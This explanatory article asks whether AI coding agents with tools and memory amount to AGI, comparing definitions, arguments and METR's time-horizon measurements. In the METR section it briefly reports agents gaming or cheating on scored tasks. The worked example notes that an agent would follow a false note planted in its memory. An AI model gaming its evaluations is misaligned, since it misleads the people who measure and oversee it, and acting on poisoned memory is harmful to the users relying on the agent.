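# Do AI agents with tools and memory count as artificial general intelligence? The claims, the definitions and the evidence

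## How a language model becomes an agent, and where the term AGI comes from

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model, carrying out the actions specified in the model's output and feeding the results back in. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence of human breadth. People who use the term disagree about what to measure, which humans to compare the machine with, and what counts as part of the machine. Since 2025, investors, executives and some researchers have claimed that agents already are AGI, or nearly are. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Sceptics answer that the software around the model hides what the model lacks. Much of the dispute is about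 which part of an agent does what.

### One call to a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. After training, a program uses the model by sending it text, called the prompt, and receiving text in return. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Engineers call this process inference. It doesn't change the weights, so the model is in the same state after a call as before it.

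*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes early chatbots as making one fast pass over knowledge that training had compressed into the weights, with no outside loop and no lasting memory. The paper adds that this knowledge is static after training and hard to update precisely. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights do not change, so a later prompt without the examples gets no benefit from them.

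Chatbots seem to remember what a user wrote ten minutes ago because software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. *Using the Messages API*, the AI company Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, says that the service keeps nothing by default and that the developer must supply the full history each time. The developer can even write some of Claude's earlier "replies" by hand, since the model has no record of its own to check them against. A trial option lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation until five minutes after the last request, but the model still depends on that transcript.

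Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. The input and the output both count toward this limit.

### The loop

An agent combines a language model with a second piece of software, the harness, which supplies the model's instructions and tools and determines what text goes into each call to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

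In Codex, for example, the harness adds several things to the user's request in the first prompt. It describes the available tools, which include one for running commands on the computer, one for keeping a plan, one for searching the web, and any that users have added. It also includes rules about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the folder the agent is working in. The model receives all of this as text, just as it receives the request.

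The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as the exact command to run. The model can't run the command itself. Code outside the model performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with everything so far included. This loop repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

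Anthropic gives a sense of scale for its own coding agent, Claude Code: a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three passes through the loop, and reworking part of a program can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin allows for hundreds. (The two companies count differently. For Anthropic a "turn" is one pass through the loop; for Bolin it is the whole journey from the user's message to the final answer.)

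According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop in an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. A closing message that reports success is therefore only model output, and somebody still has to check the work by running tests or looking at the files.

The basic design predates the current products by several years. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up, with each result shaping the next step. Researchers disagreed for some time afterwards about what counted as an agent. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recall that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers applied the term to any model that could be prompted to call a calculator, while others required planning, memory and reflection.

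### Compaction and persistent memory

Because each call repeats the whole record, long tasks become expensive. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 passes the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million in total. Providers store and reuse the computation for any opening part of the prompt that exactly matches the previous prompt, which lowers the price and speeds up the response but changes nothing else.

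According to Anthropic's engineers, a model also recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, an effect called context rot. They found it in every model, though it was milder in some. They expect it to persist with larger context windows, at least where users want the strongest performance.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the long record with a shorter version and the agent carries on from there. At first, Codex users typed a command and the model wrote a summary. Now the harness compacts the record automatically once it passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that OpenAI's servers can use but the user cannot read. Claude Code has the model summarise its history, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping repetitive tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five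 files it opened most recently. Anthropic concedes that a detail may look trivial when the summary is written but turn out to matter later.

One way around this is to keep the full record outside the context window. Anthropic's hosted agent service, which its engineers describe in *Scaling Managed Agents*, writes every event to a permanent log, and the harness can fetch old passages from it. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

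Persistent memory carries information from one session to the next. The best-known early design, MemGPT, by Charles Packer and colleagues (2023), borrows from operating systems. It treats the context window as a computer's small working memory and outside storage as its disk, and gives the model tool calls for moving text between them. Current products do something similar with ordinary files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can request that a file in a memory folder be opened, created, changed or deleted, and the developer's application does the actual reading and writing. The agent keeps and checks notes partly because Anthropic's service adds an instruction to the prompt, telling the model to look in the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context may be lost at any moment.

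People also write part of the memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry information between sessions: instructions from the user, and notes the model writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. In May 2026, the company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies the stored notes.

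### A worked example

Suppose a small firm's invoicing program fails one of its tests. Each test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a known case and compares the result with the right answer.

1. The harness assembles the first prompt from its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request to fix the failing test. The model's output is a tool call to list the memory folder, which is empty. The next output is a tool call to run the tests.
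2. The harness runs them and appends the report. For an invoice issued on 1 March the test expected a due date of 31 March, and the program gave 30 March.
3. The model receives the whole record again and outputs a request to open the file that computes due dates. The code converts the time of issue to universal time before taking the date. The test invoice went out at half past midnight in Berlin, when it was still 28 February by universal time.
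4. The next tool call edits the file so that the program takes the Berlin date first. Another reruns the tests, and they pass.
5. A further tool call creates a note in the memory folder: "Invoice dates: take the Berlin date first, then convert." The harness writes it to disk. The model then outputs a message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.
6. A week later the user opens a new session and asks for a payment reminder that goes out three days before the due date. The context window contains nothing from the earlier work. The first tool call lists the memory folder, the second opens the note, and the code for the reminder uses the Berlin date from the start.

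The agent got better at handling this firm's invoices between the two sessions because of the note saved in the folder; the model itself stayed the same. If someone deletes the note, the agent may well repeat the old mistake in a third session. If someone replaces it with a false note, the agent will probably follow that. If the firm switches to another company's model, the new model can use the same note immediately.

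| Part of the agent | Does it change during work? | What a new session starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | The same weights |
| Context | With every call | Only what the harness loads |
| Files (notes, and the project itself) | Whenever a tool call writes to them | The files as the last session left them |
| Harness | Usually only when developers revise it | The current version |

Hu and colleagues put the same division into symbols. A single agent's action at step *t* is aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q), where Q is the task, oₜ is what the agent observes (including the history visible to it), and mₜ is what it has retrieved from memory. The policy π is the rule that turns these inputs into an action, and in an agent of this kind the language model supplies it. A separate rule updates the memory, Mₜ₊₁ = E(F(Mₜ, φₜ)). The operation F selects what may be worth keeping from φₜ, the products of the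 latest step, and the operation E merges it with what is already in memory. Because M has a time index and π does not, the memory can change between steps in this notation while the policy stays fixed.

Their survey also covers designs that store memories in a model's parameters, so the division is how companies run most agents today, not the only possible design. Parameters also change when a developer trains a new model. Hu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, has already moved much of the skill of reasoning and using tools into the parameters. But this happens during the developer's training, so the Berlin firm's agent becomes a better programmer by fixing invoices only through what it writes down. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills and knowledge from experience after deployment, and researchers disagree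 about whether a folder of notes qualifies.

### Where the term comes from

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. At the time and for long afterwards, engineers normally built successful AI systems for a single task, and the systems could do nothing else. Researchers came to call this narrow AI.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared the same year, in a paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could be used in industrial or military operations wherever a human mind would otherwise be needed. Few people noticed the term. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines that could think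 about anything, and Shane Legg, a former colleague who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase. They learned that Gubrud had used it first only after they had chosen it. The book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007 and helped establish the term.

This circle used the term as a protest. The field had been through a slump in the 1990s, and talking about building real thinking machines was bad for a career; "people thought you were a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser. The word "general" marked a return to that older ambition. It did not originally mean "as good as a human", a level Goertzel calls arbitrary, and he and his colleagues expected machines to go past it to what people now call artificial superintelligence. The range of things a machine can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic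 and useless for everything else. Musser finds that recent usage has merged the two, so that many people who say AGI mean something superhuman.

### Where definitions divide

Once the term had spread beyond its founders, people who wanted to test for AGI had to decide what to measure. They could measure how many kinds of task a system can handle, how well it handles them, or how quickly it learns a new one. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn better. Testers could also look at paid work and set psychology aside. Four published definitions cover most of these options.

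- OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.
- *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind (2023), grades systems by the breadth of tasks they can do and by how their performance compares with that of skilled adults.
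- *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), asks for the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores ten areas of ability.

The definitions also differ in which humans set the standard. "Humans" in OpenAI's Charter could mean the average worker or the best specialist in each trade. A well-educated adult is a higher standard than the typical person but a lower one than a leading expert in every field. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would pass or fail depending on which standard is used.

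A further question is whether tools and memory should count as part of the system being judged. It is reasonable to include them, because people also do their jobs with notebooks, calculators and colleagues, and a firm that pays for an agent pays for the model, tools and memory together. One argument against including them is that engineers design the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and memory. Anthropic reports that this design substantially affects how well agents do on long programming jobs, so a good result may partly reflect the engineers' work.

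The boundary also shifts from one model to the next. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they built a harness that cleared the context and started afresh. When they ran the same harness with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had disappeared and the resets no longer helped. Testing Sonnet 4.5 alone would have revealed the fault, but testing it with the harness would have counted the engineers' fix as part of the machine's ability. Whether the Berlin agent learned anything from its first session similarly depends on whether its memory counts as part of the system, since all it kept was a corrected program and one line in a folder.

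## The claim that language models were general before they had tools

Some researchers think the chatbots of 2023, which had few tools and no lasting memory, were already AGI. In their view, the loops and memory that engineers have added since then only make a general machine more useful. Whether a folder of notes counts as part of the machine therefore matters most to people who think the model alone falls short of general intelligence.

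### The argument from breadth

In 2023 the magazine Noema published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and compared these models with ENIAC, an American computer from 1945. Later computers are far faster and more reliable and have far more memory, but people remember ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow sequences, loops and conditions that a programmer chose.

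The essay lists five kinds of breadth. The models had trained on text about any topic people write about online. They could do many tasks, such as summarising, translating and calling other services to take actions. They worked with images as well as text, and some with sound and video. They could converse in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task that a user described in the prompt, which the essay calls instructability. In one example, a user defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some. "Love" and "hate" would be a correct answer.

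The argument depends mainly on instructability. Engineers decide in advance what a narrow program will do. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a system narrow even if it has trained on several tasks at once, because the engineers still chose the tasks. In-context learning extends the range of tasks to anything a person can describe. It happens within a single call to the model, so on this account generality doesn't depend on an agentic loop.

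Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They see these as flaws in a general system, and think that fixing every one would amount to building a superintelligence. They also distinguish empirical critics from prescriptive ones. An empirical critic predicts that a method won't work, and a good enough test result refutes the prediction. A prescriptive critic insists that a machine must also work in a certain way, for instance by manipulating symbols, however well it does on the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism, and would change a test if it let through something that shouldn't pass.

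Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist named in the essay as a critic, replied within days. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) described the essay as one of a series of premature announcements that began with a 1960s hope of solving computer vision in one summer.

### Language as a task that contains other tasks

Agüera y Arcas has since explained why training on text should produce such breadth. In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he recalls that in 2015 his team at Google was building the software that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. Researchers called text prediction "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving AGI, so they expected the results to always be mediocre.

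One of Agüera y Arcas's examples is the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is ___". To complete it, a program needs to divide the mountain's height (5,895 metres) by the thickness of a penny (about 1.5 millimetres), which gives roughly 3.9 million. Another sentence says that Jen hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, so her friends decided to do something. Completing it requires understanding what Jen's friends think she is feeling. Any test that can be put into words can take this form, so next-word prediction includes every task that a person can do at a keyboard. Agüera y Arcas calls the restriction to keyboard tasks an enormous caveat, since it excludes folding laundry, but those tasks include the work that people did from home during the pandemic.

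Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task because users can ask an open-ended range of things of a system that has mastered it. In humans, language and reasoning can be separated, since people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division. He also sees tool use as a consequence of language, because a model that has mastered language can call on other programs where it is weak.

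The argument shows what perfect prediction would require, but no model predicts perfectly. A program can complete "Humpty ___" just by counting which words tend to follow which. Agüera y Arcas grants that easy cases like this outnumber the hard ones, which is why a small model on a phone can be useful. A good average score at predicting text is weak evidence of reasoning, so researchers have to test the hard abilities directly. When he wrote the book, the best models still failed some logic and planning tasks that most people find easy.

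### Generality and level of performance

Both arguments depend on keeping range apart from level of performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turned this distinction into a grid. The rows give the level of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. These are some of their placements from 2023:

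| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
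| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can't write a letter. The ChatGPT of 2023 could write a letter, explain a chess opening and produce a short program, often with mistakes. Stockfish has no good place on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that such a scale puts narrow AI below humans even though it beats them at some tasks.

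From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, and so rated them "Emerging AGI".

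"Levels of AGI" agrees with the Noema essay that generality is essential, but argues that it must come with adequate performance, which a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably doesn't yet have. The essay's claim fits the paper's Emerging level. Most older definitions, including Legg's, fit the Competent level, which no public system had reached. The two sides could therefore agree on everything ChatGPT could do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

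Six principles guided the grid. A definition should:

- concern what a system can do, and leave aside how it does it;
- cover both generality and performance;
- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones;
- require the potential to do the work, whether or not anyone deploys the system;
- use realistic tasks that people value;
- describe stages along a path instead of one finishing line.

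Under the fourth principle, showing that a system has the required capabilities is enough to call it AGI, but Morris and colleagues had no test that could show this. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, guessing that the share would be very high but below 100%. They called their placements of systems approximate. Refuting a claim of AGI is easier under their scheme, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

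Autonomy has its own scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything, at levels 1 to 4 AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous "agent". Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose the level and may use a very capable system as a simple tool. Separating autonomy from capability supports the view that a model can be general without running in a loop. Morris and colleagues also use "agent" more strictly than most people do now. They mean a system that acts as people would wish without continuous oversight and consults them when necessary, so a coding program that calls tools in a loop wouldn't automatically qualify.

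### A measure that ignores what is inside

Shane Legg, who co-created the grid, had earlier worked on a measure that didn't use humans as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted to rate people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. An IQ score wouldn't work because it only ranks a person against other people. They couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions, so they used rewards, as animal researchers do.

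In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, considered as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze, a card game or a simulated market.
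- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward is finite.
- V(π, μ) is the value of the agent in that environment: the total reward it can expect to collect there, averaged over chance events.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
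- Σ means that the results for all the environments are added together, and Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the total.

Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an ordinary average is impossible because E contains infinitely many environments. Some must therefore count for more than others, and they chose to give more weight to the simpler ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Any program that contains the rules of chess and an opponent is much longer than 20 bits, so Stockfish's skill at chess adds almost nothing to its total. An agent that does moderately well in many simple environments scores higher. The formula thus combines range and skill in one number, while Morris and colleagues treat them separately.

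The formula doesn't describe the inside of the agent, so a tester could use it to compare flies and chatbots, which have no parts in common but both produce actions. In Hu and colleagues' notation, π was a fixed policy with a changing memory outside it. Here π is the whole agent, including everything that helps produce the next action, so a tester could score either a bare model or a model with its harness and notes. The second might well score higher, because a bare model can use only as much of the past as fits into its context window and would lose reward wherever an early event mattered much later.

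Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest one that generates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Legg and Hutter suggest in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a practical test could run an agent through a large sample of simulated environments and combine the scores.

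Such a test would still depend on some debatable choices. The length of the shortest program varies with the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions one remedy, choosing the machine with the fewest internal states. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the same problem and adds that the weights favour simple environments too strongly, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but together they contribute almost nothing to an agent's score. The formula gives a precise meaning to judging intelligence by results across many environments, but it can't settle whether ChatGPT is general enough to count as AGI.

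### The evidence in the Nature comment

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes a fuller case that present-day models have human-level intelligence. Its four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and they ask for breadth across subjects and real competence within each.

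According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, the authors don't require general intelligence to be perfect, master every task, think like a human or exceed human abilities. They also reject the idea of one decisive test. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and the authors want to judge machines the same way.

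Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. In March 2025 another team at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Morris and colleagues had already dismissed such results as mostly showing how easy people are to fool, and Chen's team doesn't rest its case on them. The middle tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen's team thinks current models meet the lower two tiers. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which the team doesn't insist on because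 few people could make them.

The comment then answers a series of objections. Daily Nous, a site that covers the philosophy profession, quotes several of the answers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and its readers disputed them at length. One objection is that language models lack autonomy, since even coding agents usually act only when a user starts them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner, one of the readers, thought this reply was too hasty. On a view he considers plausible, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. An agentic loop would let a model do some of the pursuing, but the goal would usually still come from the user.

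The authors call the demand for a body anthropocentric and point to Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another reader, thought this inconsistent, because their definition takes human tasks as its standard and some of those tasks involve movement. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks.

Critics also complain that models "hallucinate", or state false things with confidence. The authors answer that people have false memories and biases too. But as one reader remarked, a philosophy professor can usually say which subjects she knows less well, and a model's errors are harder to predict. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to know its limits, so they would count failing to recognize them as a missing ability.

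The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that good output doesn't by itself prove intelligence. His example is a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible typed conversation. The table might not fit in the universe, but it could pass any test at a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. When a person gives good answers, we also know that a human brain produced them. Maudlin's objection applies to Legg and Hutter's measure as well, because their formula would give the table the same score as any other agent with the same outputs.

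Defenders can reasonably define AGI by what a machine can do, but how the machine works still matters for predicting what it will do next. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this point themselves. A person who passes a law exam can probably handle many related problems, but a model's pass is much weaker evidence that it can do other legal work if it was trained narrowly on that type of question.

*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Readers could accept that models have general intelligence but still deny that they meet a stricter definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

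### Topics, abilities and the cost of learning

Two of the five kinds of breadth in the Noema essay, topics and languages, come largely from what was in the training data. A library can also cover many topics and languages without being able to perform any task. *Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that training on the public web made models much broader than programs that predict house prices or play Go, but still far less general than people. The case for broad ability therefore has to rest on the tasks that models perform, especially new ones that a user describes in the prompt. By 2026 that case was stronger than it had been in 2023, because the expert tier of the Nature comment includes problem-solving in several fields. It still covers only work done through text and images.

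Even if models passed every such test, Joscha Bach's objection would remain. He argues that a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person after reading far less, and would not need vast computing power for the simplest query. No person meets the reading standard, since it requires reading far less than people do. It is too strict as a test of generality, and using it as one would again confuse range with level. A milder version of the objection compares models with children, who learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a model needs.

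The Nature comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays just as well as one who took one year. Johnson reports that the authors also regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not part of its definition. Elisa Freschi, who argued against the comment on Daily Nous, thinks the chess comparison overlooks the size of the gap. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns while a language model relies on sheer volume.

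The chess reply works for a skill that someone already has, but less well for new ones. If both masters had to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, most people would bet on the one who needed a single year for chess. Morris and colleagues make learning new skills part of generality, so slow learning would limit a system's future abilities as well as reflect badly on its past. In-context learning only partly answers this objection, because a trained model can pick up the idea of an equiantonym from one sentence but doesn't keep it for later conversations.

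Legg and Hutter's formula penalizes only part of what Bach complains about. It doesn't lower an agent's score for the computing power it uses or for anything it read before the test. Slow learning during the test does lower the score, because the agent collects less reward while it works out what to do. François Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes prior knowledge and practice into account, so a model that had read the whole internet could do well by Legg and Hutter's measure and poorly by his.

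## Sequoia's claim that coding agents are AGI

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, announced in their January 2026 essay *2026: This is AGI* that AGI had arrived and that coding agents were the first example of it. They think models lacked something AGI requires until engineers ran them in a loop. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, by contrast, considered the model itself general, even without a loop.

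### The argument

Grady and Huang define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". A person who can do this has some background knowledge, can reason about it, and can iterate, which means trying something, looking at the result and trying again. In their account, AI gained these abilities in stages. Knowledge came from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it made ChatGPT possible in 2022. Reasoning came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. Iteration came in the weeks before the essay, when Claude Code and similar agents became good enough to work alone for hours, fixing their mistakes and choosing the next step. Grady and Huang conclude that such long-horizon agents are "functionally AGI".

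Sequoia's main example is about recruiting. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations, who must be respected by senior engineers and enjoy using Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn and gets hundreds of profiles, but job titles don't show who is good at the work. It then searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers, keeps those whose talks drew a strong response and checks their Twitter accounts. A dozen have a real following. Three of those have been posting less, which may mean they are losing interest in their jobs. One has just announced a new role and another runs a newly funded company. The third works for a firm that has laid off marketing staff, and the agent drafts an email to her. The search takes 31 minutes.

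This is a story about what agents can do, not an experiment. Grady and Huang don't identify the founder or the agent, or report how often such searches succeed. The story ends with the draft, so readers don't learn whether the candidate wanted to leave or would have been good at the new job.

The Sequoia partners disclaim any "moral authority" to propose a technical definition of AGI, admit that theirs is imprecise and don't expect it to settle philosophical debates. They also concede that agents hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, though they think engineers can fix more and more of these failures. "We are investors," they write, and much of the essay advises founders on building and selling agents. Sequoia profits when AI companies become more valuable, so its partners have an interest in the claim, which is a reason to check its premises.

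### What the definition excludes

The definition doesn't specify a range of subjects, a success rate or a human standard to compare against. A satellite navigation program has a map, works out a route and finds a new one when the driver misses a turn, so on a loose reading it figures things out. Grady and Huang would surely not call it AGI, presumably because it can only find routes. If so, their definition needs a breadth requirement that they never state.

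Grady and Huang's three ingredients exclude the chatbots that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted as general, because those chatbots lacked iteration. This criterion depends on how a system works, even though Grady and Huang write that they care less about how a thing happens than about whether it happens. It also conflicts with the position of Morris and colleagues, who wanted a definition to concern only what a system can do.

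The claim is also hard to disprove, because Grady and Huang accept that agents fail but don't say what failure rate would be too high. They also suggest a more concrete test, that a machine is AGI if you can hire it, and list products that already "function as" a law firm's associate, a recruiter or a mathematician. An employer could check this by comparing a product with an employee across all the duties of the job, but the essay contains no such comparison. OpenAI's Charter at least specifies the scope as most economically valuable work.

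### How METR calculates a time horizon

The claim that agents can do hours of work by themselves is easier to test. For this claim, Grady and Huang rely on METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current method on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The calculation has four steps.

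1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.
2. It hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it generally uses an expert's estimate.
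3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. To find the 80% horizon, METR looks for the shorter task at which the same curve gives 0.8.

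The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's original set of tasks, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. On a curve through both points, the 90% horizon would be just under 7 minutes. An employer would probably dismiss a person who failed one in ten tasks of that length.

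A horizon measures how hard a task is, so it doesn't show how long an agent can run unattended, even for agents that people leave running for weeks. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR's human workers also start each task without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would often be quicker. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

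### Recent horizons and their limits

The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026), which expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the results. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from METR's June evaluation.

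| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
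| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of around 16 hours and a notice that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above that length. To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR without a good upper limit. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. The new collection raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%.

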